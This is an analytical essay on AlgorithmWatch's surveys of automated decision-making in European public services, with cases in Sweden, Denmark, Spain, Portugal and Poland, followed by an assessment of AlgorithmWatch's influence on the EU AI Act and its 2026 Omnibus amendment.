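Simon Vinge, chief economist of a professional union, asked Trelleborg in 2018 how the software made decisions and eventually received some screenshots and a flow chart. The journalist Freddi Ramel asked for the source code, and when the town called it a trade secret, he went to court and won. Analysts could work out the outline of a decision tree from the 136,000 lines of code, but they could not interpret the rules with certainty without the data and other programs that the code relied on. The code also still contained the names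 and social security numbers of about 250 people. Kaun and Taranu (2020), in *Sweden*, say that some of the exposed data concerned home care for the elderly.

Trelleborg is the survey's clearest example of both the success and the limits of transparency. The court ruled that the public could see the code, but Vinge thought having it changed nothing. Access to the code did not stop the system or show whether its decisions were right.

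The Danish town of Gladsaxe and two other municipalities planned a model to identify vulnerable children early by giving their families points. A parent's mental illness counted for 3,000 points, a missed medical appointment for 1,000, unemployment for 500 and a missed dental appointment for 300. *Denmark* (Alfter, 2020) reports that the municipalities did not get permission to roll out the model, but Gladsaxe said in late 2018 that it had continued developing the algorithm with statistical data on children who had already received special support. Work stopped in 2019 after the data protection authority refused permission and the press criticised the project.

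The model never went into general use, so there is no record of how many children it would have helped or how many families it would have wrongly accused. Aarhus University announced a research project on a similar tool in 2020. In 2024 Therese Moreau Hansen, Roberta Sinatra and Vedran Sekara audited a Danish decision-support algorithm for child protection and found that its risk scores discriminated by age.

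### Domestic violence in Spain

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate whether a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer another attack. An officer goes through a form with her and marks whether factors such as weapons, jealousy or economic dependence are present. A formula gives more weight to factors that studies have linked to repeat violence and assigns one of five risk levels. Each level has set measures, from occasional discreet checks to a guard on the woman's house. Officers can raise the level, but a 2014 study found that they left it unchanged in 95 per cent of cases.

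Chiusi and colleagues offer VioGén as one of their few positive examples, with "reasonable performance indexes". The phrase comes from AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), which relies on a 2017 study by Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of the system, and his team. They found an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.658 and 0.8. AUC is the probability that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen woman who suffers another attack than to one who does not. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

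AlgorithmWatch compared this range with cancer screening, where 0.7 to 0.9 counts as good, and concluded that VioGén works. The lower end of VioGén's range is below 0.7. But the AUC may understate how well the system predicts, because the police protect women with high scores, and if the protection succeeds, the case looks like a false alarm. The AUC also doesn't measure whether that protection prevents violence.

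Critics cite a leaked judicial document showing that, of 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker, 14 had a low or "non-specific" risk rating. The significance of this figure depends on how many women had such ratings overall. If about 93 per cent did, the scores were no help in predicting who would be killed, though they were of some slight help if the share was higher. *Spain* (Calatayud, 2020) reports that the published figures mix first and follow-up assessments, and that years sometimes passed between a low rating and a killing, so it is hard to draw conclusions from them. The developers took the problem seriously enough to add a separate scale for lethal violence in 2019, after which the number of high-risk cases almost doubled.

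The main outside study since then is Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Eticas, a Spanish firm that audits algorithms, had offered the interior ministry a free and confidential internal audit, which never took place. Eticas then worked with the Ana Bella Foundation, a survivors' group, and drew on public sources and the experiences of women, lawyers and civil society groups. It observed that most studies of VioGén came from researchers who had helped develop the system. Eticas announced in its publicity that the system rates women's risk too low, but acknowledged in the audit that external tools could not be conclusive.

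Similar cases have continued. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that Lobna Hemid was killed by her husband seven weeks after VioGén rated her risk as low. Pressly and Escribano's *Spain*, for the BBC, investigates the 2025 death of Lina Guillen, who had a medium rating. The government's best figure in defence of VioGén is that repeat attacks have fallen from 40 per cent of cases to about 15 per cent since 2007. But a broad law against gender violence, passed in 2004, may have contributed to the fall, and if more women now report less severe abuse, that alone would lower the percentage. VioGén very likely predicts better than chance and may have saved many lives, but nobody outside the ministry has had the data to show it.

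### Prescriptions in Portugal, bank accounts in Poland

Portugal's health service introduced central automated checks on prescriptions in 2016. The control centre runs queries to find, for example, doctors who prescribe the most expensive medicines or have more than 100 packages dispensed at one pharmacy in one day. Simões (2020) reports in *Automated verification of prescriptions helped crackdown on medical fraud* that a year later the system had flagged fraud worth €20 million.

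Chiusi and colleagues wrote that the system had "reportedly" cut fraud by 80 per cent in a single year. AlgorithmWatch's press release, *Vast increase of Automated Decision-Making and AI-Based Systems in Europe* (2020), dropped the "reportedly". The qualifier was needed because measuring an 80 per cent fall requires an estimate of all fraud, including fraud that nobody caught, and the €20 million covers only what the checks flagged. Portugal was also moving from paper to electronic prescriptions at the time, which makes forgery harder even without any analysis. No independent evaluation seems to have tested the figure since. The checks may well be useful, but the 80 per cent figure is weak evidence.

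Poland's tax authorities could claim success on similar grounds. Their system, STIR, analyses companies' bank data for signs of VAT fraud, and the authorities can freeze suspicious accounts. In 2019 they froze 537 accounts belonging to 113 entities and estimated the savings at 584 million złoty (about €133 million), according to figures AlgorithmWatch obtained. Szczygieł (2020) reports in *Pre-crime at the tax office* that some of the companies say the system wrongly targeted them. They will struggle to prove it, because disclosing STIR's algorithms or risk indicators is punishable under Polish law by up to five years in prison.

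The editors used Portugal as an example of benefit and Poland as an example of secrecy. Both choices are defensible, but in each case the evidence of benefit is an official estimate.

### Face recognition and unenforced laws

Face recognition was "nearly absent" from the 2019 edition, but in the 2020 edition Chiusi and colleagues found it in schools, stadiums, airports and casinos. They called this perhaps the newest and most worrying development in the survey. Some systems were inaccurate. When researchers at the University of Essex reviewed British police trials, they could confidently confirm only 8 of 42 matches.

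Regulators and protesters stopped several projects. The French data protection authority ruled against face recognition in high schools, and its Swedish counterpart fined a municipality 200,000 kronor, about €20,000, for using it to register the attendance of 22 pupils. The pupils had consented, but the authority held that they had no real choice because they depended on the school. In London, the developer of the King's Cross estate switched off its system within weeks of press reports. But Slovenia legalised police use of face recognition five years after it had begun, and a Belgian police system remained "partially active" despite a temporary ban.

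The other finding common to all the countries was secrecy, which legislation had not ended. France had required algorithmic transparency since 2016, but an exception exempted Parcoursup, the system that sorts university applicants. Spanish law requires public bodies to name an authority responsible for supervising automated administrative actions and, where appropriate, auditing the source code. Calatayud found that these bodies still released very little. Eticas identified one reason: the audit rule covers only fully automated systems. It does not apply to VioGén because an officer can change the score, though officers almost never do. Article 22 of the GDPR has a similar gap.

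A later case in Spain, by contrast, showed that transparency law can work. The non-profit newsroom Civio had found that BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills, was refusing eligible people. In 2019 Civio began a legal challenge to obtain the source code. The Supreme Court ruled in its favour in 2025, after six years, which is a long wait for people who cannot pay for electricity.

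### How much the catalogue can support

Chiusi and colleagues wrote that the use of ADM had "vastly increased in just over a year", but they had no earlier measurement to compare with. The first survey was done quickly and covered fewer countries, and neither survey drew a sample. A longer list in 2020 could reflect more systems, more researchers or more press interest. This applies to face recognition too, although the number of dated pilots and purchases makes a real increase there quite likely.

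The survey's best count suggests that ADM use was low. Kaun and Taranu sent freedom of information requests to 321 Swedish government agencies in November 2019, and 213 replied. Only 15, or 7 per cent, said they relied on ADM. Some were unsure what the term meant, so the true figure may be higher. Among Sweden's 290 municipalities, 16 used software robots in social benefits, and only Trelleborg let them make the decision. These figures are hard to reconcile with the introduction's statement about society that "we have automated it already".

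A later Danish count gives some support to the claim of growth. *Mapping the automated decision making landscape*, a working paper from a European research project on welfare, found that 37 of Denmark's 98 municipalities had ADM projects, smart-city projects or both, and that most of the existing projects had started in 2019 or later. But a list of existing projects leaves out older ones that have ended, which makes recent years look busier. Use probably did rise around 2020, but the claim that it rose "vastly" is a guess.

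The second claim is that the "vast majority" of uses are more likely to endanger people than to benefit them. Chiusi and colleagues qualify it in the next sentence, saying that truly judging the impact would take more transparency and more data. A week after publication, Chiusi's slides for a journalism conference, *Automating Society 2020* (Chiusi, 2020), limited the claim to uses "recorded in AS2020". The evidence supports no broader claim, because journalists and civil society researchers hear about systems when something has gone wrong, and a program that pays benefits correctly gets no coverage.

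The claim still has some support. The editors wanted positive cases and had contributors in sixteen countries, so their failure to find many suggests at least that public bodies seldom publish good evidence of benefit. Open Data Kosovo (2023) reports a similar impression from a later mapping, in which most systems served state control over citizens and few directly improved their well-being. But a lack of evidence of benefit does not show that a system is harmful, and the press release blurred this difference. It listed Denmark's profiling of unemployed people among the failures, on the grounds that the system did not predict their prospects accurately. Alfter's account of the tool describes a political dispute and a data protection authority's finding that the plans were lawful, but mentions no test of accuracy.

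### The recommendations

In 2019 AlgorithmWatch did not ask for a ban on any use. In 2020 it and the Bertelsmann Stiftung called on the EU to ban, until further notice, public uses of face recognition that "might amount to mass surveillance". They did not say which uses would meet that description.

The 2020 report's first demand was for EU legislation requiring member states to keep public registers of the ADM systems in their public sectors. Each entry would give the system's purpose, an explanation of its logic and the name of its developer, in a form readable by both people and computers. Private systems with a significant impact on people would face similar disclosure rules. Kayser-Bril, in *The year algorithms escaped quarantine*, notes that Amsterdam and Helsinki launched registers in 2020, each listing some of the city's systems. Residents of Dutch neighbourhoods could have learned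 from a register that SyRI existed and roughly how it worked, but not whether it was accurate. The report therefore also called for binding rules to give researchers, journalists and civil society groups access to training data and results, with safeguards modelled on those for sharing health data.

National centres of expertise would advise governments and companies and help regulators build skills, but would have no regulatory powers. The report also recommended better public education about algorithms and support for civil society groups as watchdogs. AlgorithmWatch is such a group and stands to gain, but the report's cases support the recommendation. Outsiders brought the SyRI case, forced the release of the Trelleborg code and exposed the faults in BOSCO.

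On audits the report was candid about how little anyone had worked out. It asked policymakers to fund research and involve the people affected, and a footnote listed the questions still open:

- which services and products need an audit, and how to adapt it to each;
- when a public institution should do it and when private experts may;
- how to distinguish assessment at the design stage from assessment in operation;
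- how to trade off qualities such as simplicity, precision and privacy;
- what information auditors need, and whether they need access to the running system;
- how much proof to demand from vendors;
- whether designers must make systems auditable from the start;
- what an auditor may publish when nobody fixes the problems;
- who audits the auditors.

The survey's cases partly answer the question about information. In Trelleborg the analysts had the code but no data, and in Spain Eticas had neither. Both groups learned something, but neither could establish how often the system it studied was wrong.

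### No third edition

AlgorithmWatch and the Bertelsmann Stiftung followed the report with national editions presenting findings from the same research, including a Swiss one in January 2021 and a Spanish one in February. No third European edition seems to have appeared. The two surveys are therefore separate snapshots, and no one has repeated the count in the same countries with the same method to confirm the growth reported in the second.

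## AlgorithmWatch and the EU AI Act, 2020 to 2026

The European Commission was already preparing a law on AI when AlgorithmWatch called for EU legislation on public registers in October 2020. The AI Act became law in 2024. It contains versions of several things AlgorithmWatch had asked for, with wide exceptions for police and migration authorities. A 2026 amendment postponed much of the act. AlgorithmWatch credits pressure from civil society for the main gains. This is plausible for the coalition it belonged to, but there is little evidence of how much AlgorithmWatch itself contributed.

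### What the Act regulates

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. Article 5 bans some practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview counts nine such bans. Annex III lists high-risk uses in fields such as hiring, credit, welfare, policing and border control. The company that supplies a high-risk system (the "provider") must manage the risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. The organisation that uses it (the "deployer") has fewer duties. AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices can also be high-risk. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Providers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which under Recital 110 can include problems in keeping a model under human control. AlgorithmWatch, which in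 2019 had wanted to confine debate to current systems, welcomed these duties in 2023 but thought them rather minimal.

The Act applies only to "AI systems", and the definition narrowed during the negotiations. The Commission's draft of April 2021 included statistical and logic-based methods, which would have covered a lot of older software. The final Article 3 requires a system to infer from its inputs how to produce an output, and Recital 12 excludes programs that only execute rules written by people. AlgorithmWatch had chosen the term ADM to include such programs. If people wrote all the rules in Trelleborg's welfare software, it probably falls outside the Act, even though it refuses applications without a caseworker. AlgorithmWatch did not mention this gap in its main verdicts on the final law.

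### From the White Paper to a joint campaign

The European Commission's White Paper of February 2020 proposed new binding rules, mainly for high-risk uses of AI. In a leaked draft, the Commission had considered a temporary ban on face recognition in public places, but it dropped the idea. AlgorithmWatch took part in the consultation on the White Paper, a few months before it published its second survey.

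The Commission's draft law partly met AlgorithmWatch's demand for public registers. It provided for a public EU database of high-risk systems, but required only providers to register. The public could have learned that a welfare-scoring program was on sale, but not which towns used it. In August 2021 AlgorithmWatch argued in a submission that the draft fell short of the EU's own ambitions on governance and enforcement. That November it joined more than a hundred organisations in a common statement. The signatories wanted deployers to register their use of high-risk systems and, before using them, to publish an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. They also asked for rights to explanation and redress, and for full bans on predictive policing and on remote biometric identification in public (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other features).

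### Gains and loopholes

Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on the law in December 2023. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Act deal* described the new impact assessment and transparency duties as "big wins" weakened by "major loopholes". The coalition took a harsher view in April 2024, once it had the final text. Its joint analysis, *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (AlgorithmWatch, 2024), goes through the demands one by one.

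For most high-risk systems, the EU register contains what AlgorithmWatch asked for in 2020. Providers must register a system before they sell it, and public bodies must register before they use one. According to the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page, an entry includes the provider's name, the system's intended purpose and a "basic and concise description" of its data and operating logic. Public bodies add a summary of their impact assessment. Private deployers don't have to register, so the register doesn't show which employers use a given program to sort applicants.

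Police, migration, asylum and border systems go into a non-public section of the EU database. According to the European Commission's *Article 49* page, only the Commission and certain national authorities can see this section, and its entries omit the description of each system's data and logic. The law is less open on this point than the 2021 draft, which put these systems in the public database and withheld only their instructions for use. Annex III covers police tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. If VioGén counts as AI under the Act, the Spanish police will therefore have to register it in the non-public section, and neither Eticas nor the women whose risk it assesses will be able to see the entry.

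The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 is narrower than the coalition wanted. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, the duty falls on public bodies, on private companies that provide public services such as healthcare or housing, and on certain others such as banks and insurers. Ordinary employers are exempt, so most clients of a company like Digital Minds would not have to carry out an assessment. Deployers must list the risks of harm and what they will do if the harm occurs. The coalition objected that deployers need not prevent the risks or judge whether they are acceptable, and that negotiators had removed a duty to involve affected people. The Parliament's version of June 2023 would have forbidden deployers to use a system if they could not find a way to mitigate its risks. Other law still requires public bodies to respect fundamental rights, but in the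 SyRI case the claimants had to go to court to establish that the Dutch government had not done so.

The right to an explanation may be the most useful gain for individuals. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the wording, which lets people ask for an explanation when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system and the decision significantly affects them. The right applies even if a human signed off the decision, so Article 86 covers many of the cases that Article 22 of the GDPR misses. The deployer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but doesn't have to show that the decision was right.

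The right to complain in Article 85 is weaker. The authority that supervises the market must take complaints into account, but the article doesn't guarantee the complainant a decision. The coalition also wrote that public interest organisations cannot complain. This seems wrong, because the text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* gives the right to "any natural or legal person", which includes registered charities. Unlike the GDPR, however, the Act has no rule that lets an organisation lodge a complaint on someone's behalf.

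Article 5 bans police from using live biometric identification in public, except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or look for suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must authorise each use, and the country must first pass a law that allows it. The coalition said the Act "paves the way to legalise" the practice. But the ban remains in any country that passes no such law. In *EU Parliament votes on AI Act* (2024), AlgorithmWatch joined 16 other organisations in asking Germany for a complete national ban.

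The Act does not ban searches of recorded footage. AlgorithmWatch complained that the mere threat of a criminal offence could justify them, since negotiators had removed the provision limiting them to serious crimes. The coalition considered such searches as invasive as live recognition, and it does make little difference to someone at a demonstration whether the police identify them that afternoon or the next day.

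The ban on predictive policing covers only predictions that a person will commit a crime, and only when they are based solely on profiling or personality traits. Neither the ban nor the high-risk list covers forecasts about places, so the Act leaves much the same legal gap around the Belgian burglary software that AlgorithmWatch described in 2019. The coalition understated another ban when it wrote that biometric categorisation is prohibited in workplaces and education, a limit that actually applies to emotion recognition. The Act forbids anyone to sort individuals by biometric data to infer traits such as their race or political opinions, with exceptions for some labelling and filtering of data and some police work.

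AlgorithmWatch's remaining complaint concerned Article 6(3), which lets a provider conclude that its system is not high-risk even though Annex III covers the use. A provider may do so if, for example, the system only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares a decision that a person takes. The coalition blamed industry lobbying and called the result "a self-regulatory exercise". The criticism has some merit, because software that only prepares a decision can largely determine it. But the phrase overstates the loophole. A provider can't claim the exemption for a system that profiles people, which keeps credit scoring and most screening of job applicants or benefit claimants in the high-risk class. Authorities can also overrule the provider, and can fine one that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

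### Who won the safeguards?

AlgorithmWatch wrote in December 2023 that the impact assessment and the transparency duties for deployers were "thanks to the intense advocacy efforts of civil society organizations". It repeated this claim in February 2024. Readers can partly check the claim by comparing successive versions of the law.

| | Commission draft, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Act, 2024 |
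|---|---|---|---|
| Public bodies register the systems they use | No | Yes | Yes, but police and migration entries are secret |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | No | Nearly all deployers of high-risk systems | Public bodies, public services, some banks and insurers |
| Right to an explanation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Right to complain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Live biometric identification by police in public | Banned with exceptions | Banned | Banned with exceptions |
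| Predicting crimes by individuals | High-risk | Banned if based on profiling | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality |
| Provider can declare a listed system not high-risk | No | Yes, after notifying an authority | Yes, after registering it |

The order of events fits the claim. The provisions in the first four rows were missing from the draft, the coalition asked for them in November 2021, and the Parliament adopted them a year and a half later. But others wanted the same things, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The Commission's own expert group had recommended fundamental rights impact assessments in its 2019 ethics guidelines, and more than 150 academics called for them in September 2023. The member states' position of December 2022 already required public bodies to register, except in policing and migration. The European consumer organisation BEUC writes in *Consumers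 right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it "successfully called for" Article 86.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. These counts show unequal access to the Commission, but they don't measure influence, and the Parliament made most of the changes the coalition wanted. The coalition's losses are more informative. It did well when it asked for procedures and badly when governments wanted to keep powers for their police. Angela Müller, head of policy at AlgorithmWatch, drew a similar conclusion in its *AI Act about to finally become law?* (2024), where she blamed the "disproportionate influence" of national governments and law enforcement lobbies.

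AlgorithmWatch's own share is even harder to isolate. Two of the eleven named contributors to the joint analysis of April 2024 came from AlgorithmWatch, and Aszódi (2024), in *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights*, thanks Sarah Chander of the Equinox Racial Justice Institute for leading the group over three years. The register is the most likely link between AlgorithmWatch's research and the Act, because its entries closely match the 2020 recommendation. But Amsterdam and Helsinki already had registers by then, and almost anyone designing one would include purpose, logic and developer. The inventory's finding that few ethics guidelines had enforcement supported having some law, but not these provisions in particular. It seems fair to credit the coalition with helping to secure the impact assessment and the register of public use, and AlgorithmWatch with being an active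 member of the coalition.

### The AI Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, before the high-risk duties had started, the Commission proposed amending the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The Parliament approved the negotiated version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The member states approved it on 29 June. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates its publication to 24 July. The amendment entered into force three days later, less than a week before the high-risk duties were originally due to start.

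The adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI, including the impact assessment. Registration and the right to an explanation are elsewhere in the Act and have formally applied since August 2026. But both apply only to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is also delayed, so they seem to cover no systems until December 2027. People can already use their right to complain when the Act's bans are breached.

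The Commission had also wanted to drop the requirement to register systems that providers consider exempt under Article 6(3). The Parliament and Council kept the requirement but shortened the entry. Providers still have to name the condition they rely on, but no longer have to summarise their grounds or list the countries where they sell the system. Outsiders will see, for instance, that a company considers its program "preparatory", but not why. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

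The Omnibus also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent, and on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban on "nudification" to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. A provider breaks the rule if it designed the system for this purpose, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without significant technical changes and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for this purpose, not by producing such material accidentally.

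### How a delay becomes an exemption

The Act does not apply to high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For example, a CV-sorting program first sold in November 2027 would not have to meet the high-risk requirements, then or later, if its design stayed the same. The company could also keep selling it to new customers, because under Recital 39 of the Omnibus the relevant date is when the first unit of a "type and model" went on the market. The Omnibus postponed the cut-off for such programs, previously August 2026, by sixteen months. This gave providers more time to prepare, but it also increased the number of systems that may never have to comply.

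Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, makes this point about hiring software in Soares (2026), *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. In the same article, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that companies now have an incentive to launch their riskiest systems before the deadline. The exemption matters less if designs change often, and AI products now change quickly, so many could lose it within a few years. But the rule also gives providers a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that would make the system fairer.

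The bans apply to both old and new systems, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. These rules prevent a permanent exemption in welfare or policing, but some of the public systems AlgorithmWatch most wanted registered could remain unregistered until almost ten years after it asked.

### Was the delay justified?

In *The AI Omnibus*, AlgorithmWatch endorsed a joint analysis with European Digital Rights and others, and wrote that the amendment "should not have happened". It argued that the Commission should have produced the missing standards and guidance instead of reopening the law, and that companies could now treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the digital industry, argued in *AI omnibus* (2026) that a delay was unavoidable because the technical standards would not be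 ready, guidance was pending, and several countries were still setting up their authorities.

DIGITALEUROPE was right on the facts. Hanane Taidi, whose association represents the companies that assess products under the Act, told Euronews in *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) that many countries had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming authorities. Her members earn money when the Act works, so they had little reason to exaggerate. But DIGITALEUROPE went too far in concluding that compliance was "not realistically possible". A provider can show directly that it meets the requirements without relying on the standards, though this costs more and small companies would struggle.

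The case for waiting is also much stronger for some duties than for others. An agreed standard helps a provider that has to prove its system is accurate and robust. A town that uses welfare software can register it and describe whom it might harm without such a standard, although it needs some information from the provider. The need for standards therefore does not explain why the Omnibus delayed the impact assessment along with the technical requirements. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to go further and drop registration requirements and "duplicative impact assessments" where they add burden without improving safety.

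Both organisations criticised the process. DIGITALEUROPE asked for a separate, fast law covering only the delay, because tying it to other amendments forced lawmakers to choose "urgency over quality". AlgorithmWatch complained of weak evidence, a rushed timetable and too little consultation of public-interest groups. On the last point, Soares cites an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, in which 69 per cent of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 per cent with NGOs.

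AlgorithmWatch's objection to the new rules on sensitive data is less convincing. The Omnibus lets more organisations process data on ethnicity or health, for example, to detect and correct bias, provided that other data are not enough and they delete the sensitive data afterwards. AlgorithmWatch feared that this would make such processing normal. Yet it has asked since 2019 for authorities that can examine models for bias, and it is hard to tell whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it.

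Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the Omnibus from the other side in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She thinks the Act overregulates and that the delay leaves its faults in place. For instance, the same standard has to serve healthcare, policing and education, and few bodies are qualified to assess products under several EU laws at once. A start-up that doesn't know which procedure applies to it may still not know in December 2027. She adds that complicated rules favour companies with enough lawyers and don't necessarily protect rights any better. She welcomes the ban on intimate imagery as a targeted response to a specific problem.

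Her point about the delay is persuasive, and AlgorithmWatch could accept much of it. Her broader claim, that the Act put fundamental rights ahead of innovation, is less well supported. The faults she describes are mostly in the Act's procedures for certifying products and classifying models. The EU could simplify those procedures without changing the register, the impact assessment or the right to an explanation, the parts AlgorithmWatch and its partners had campaigned for.
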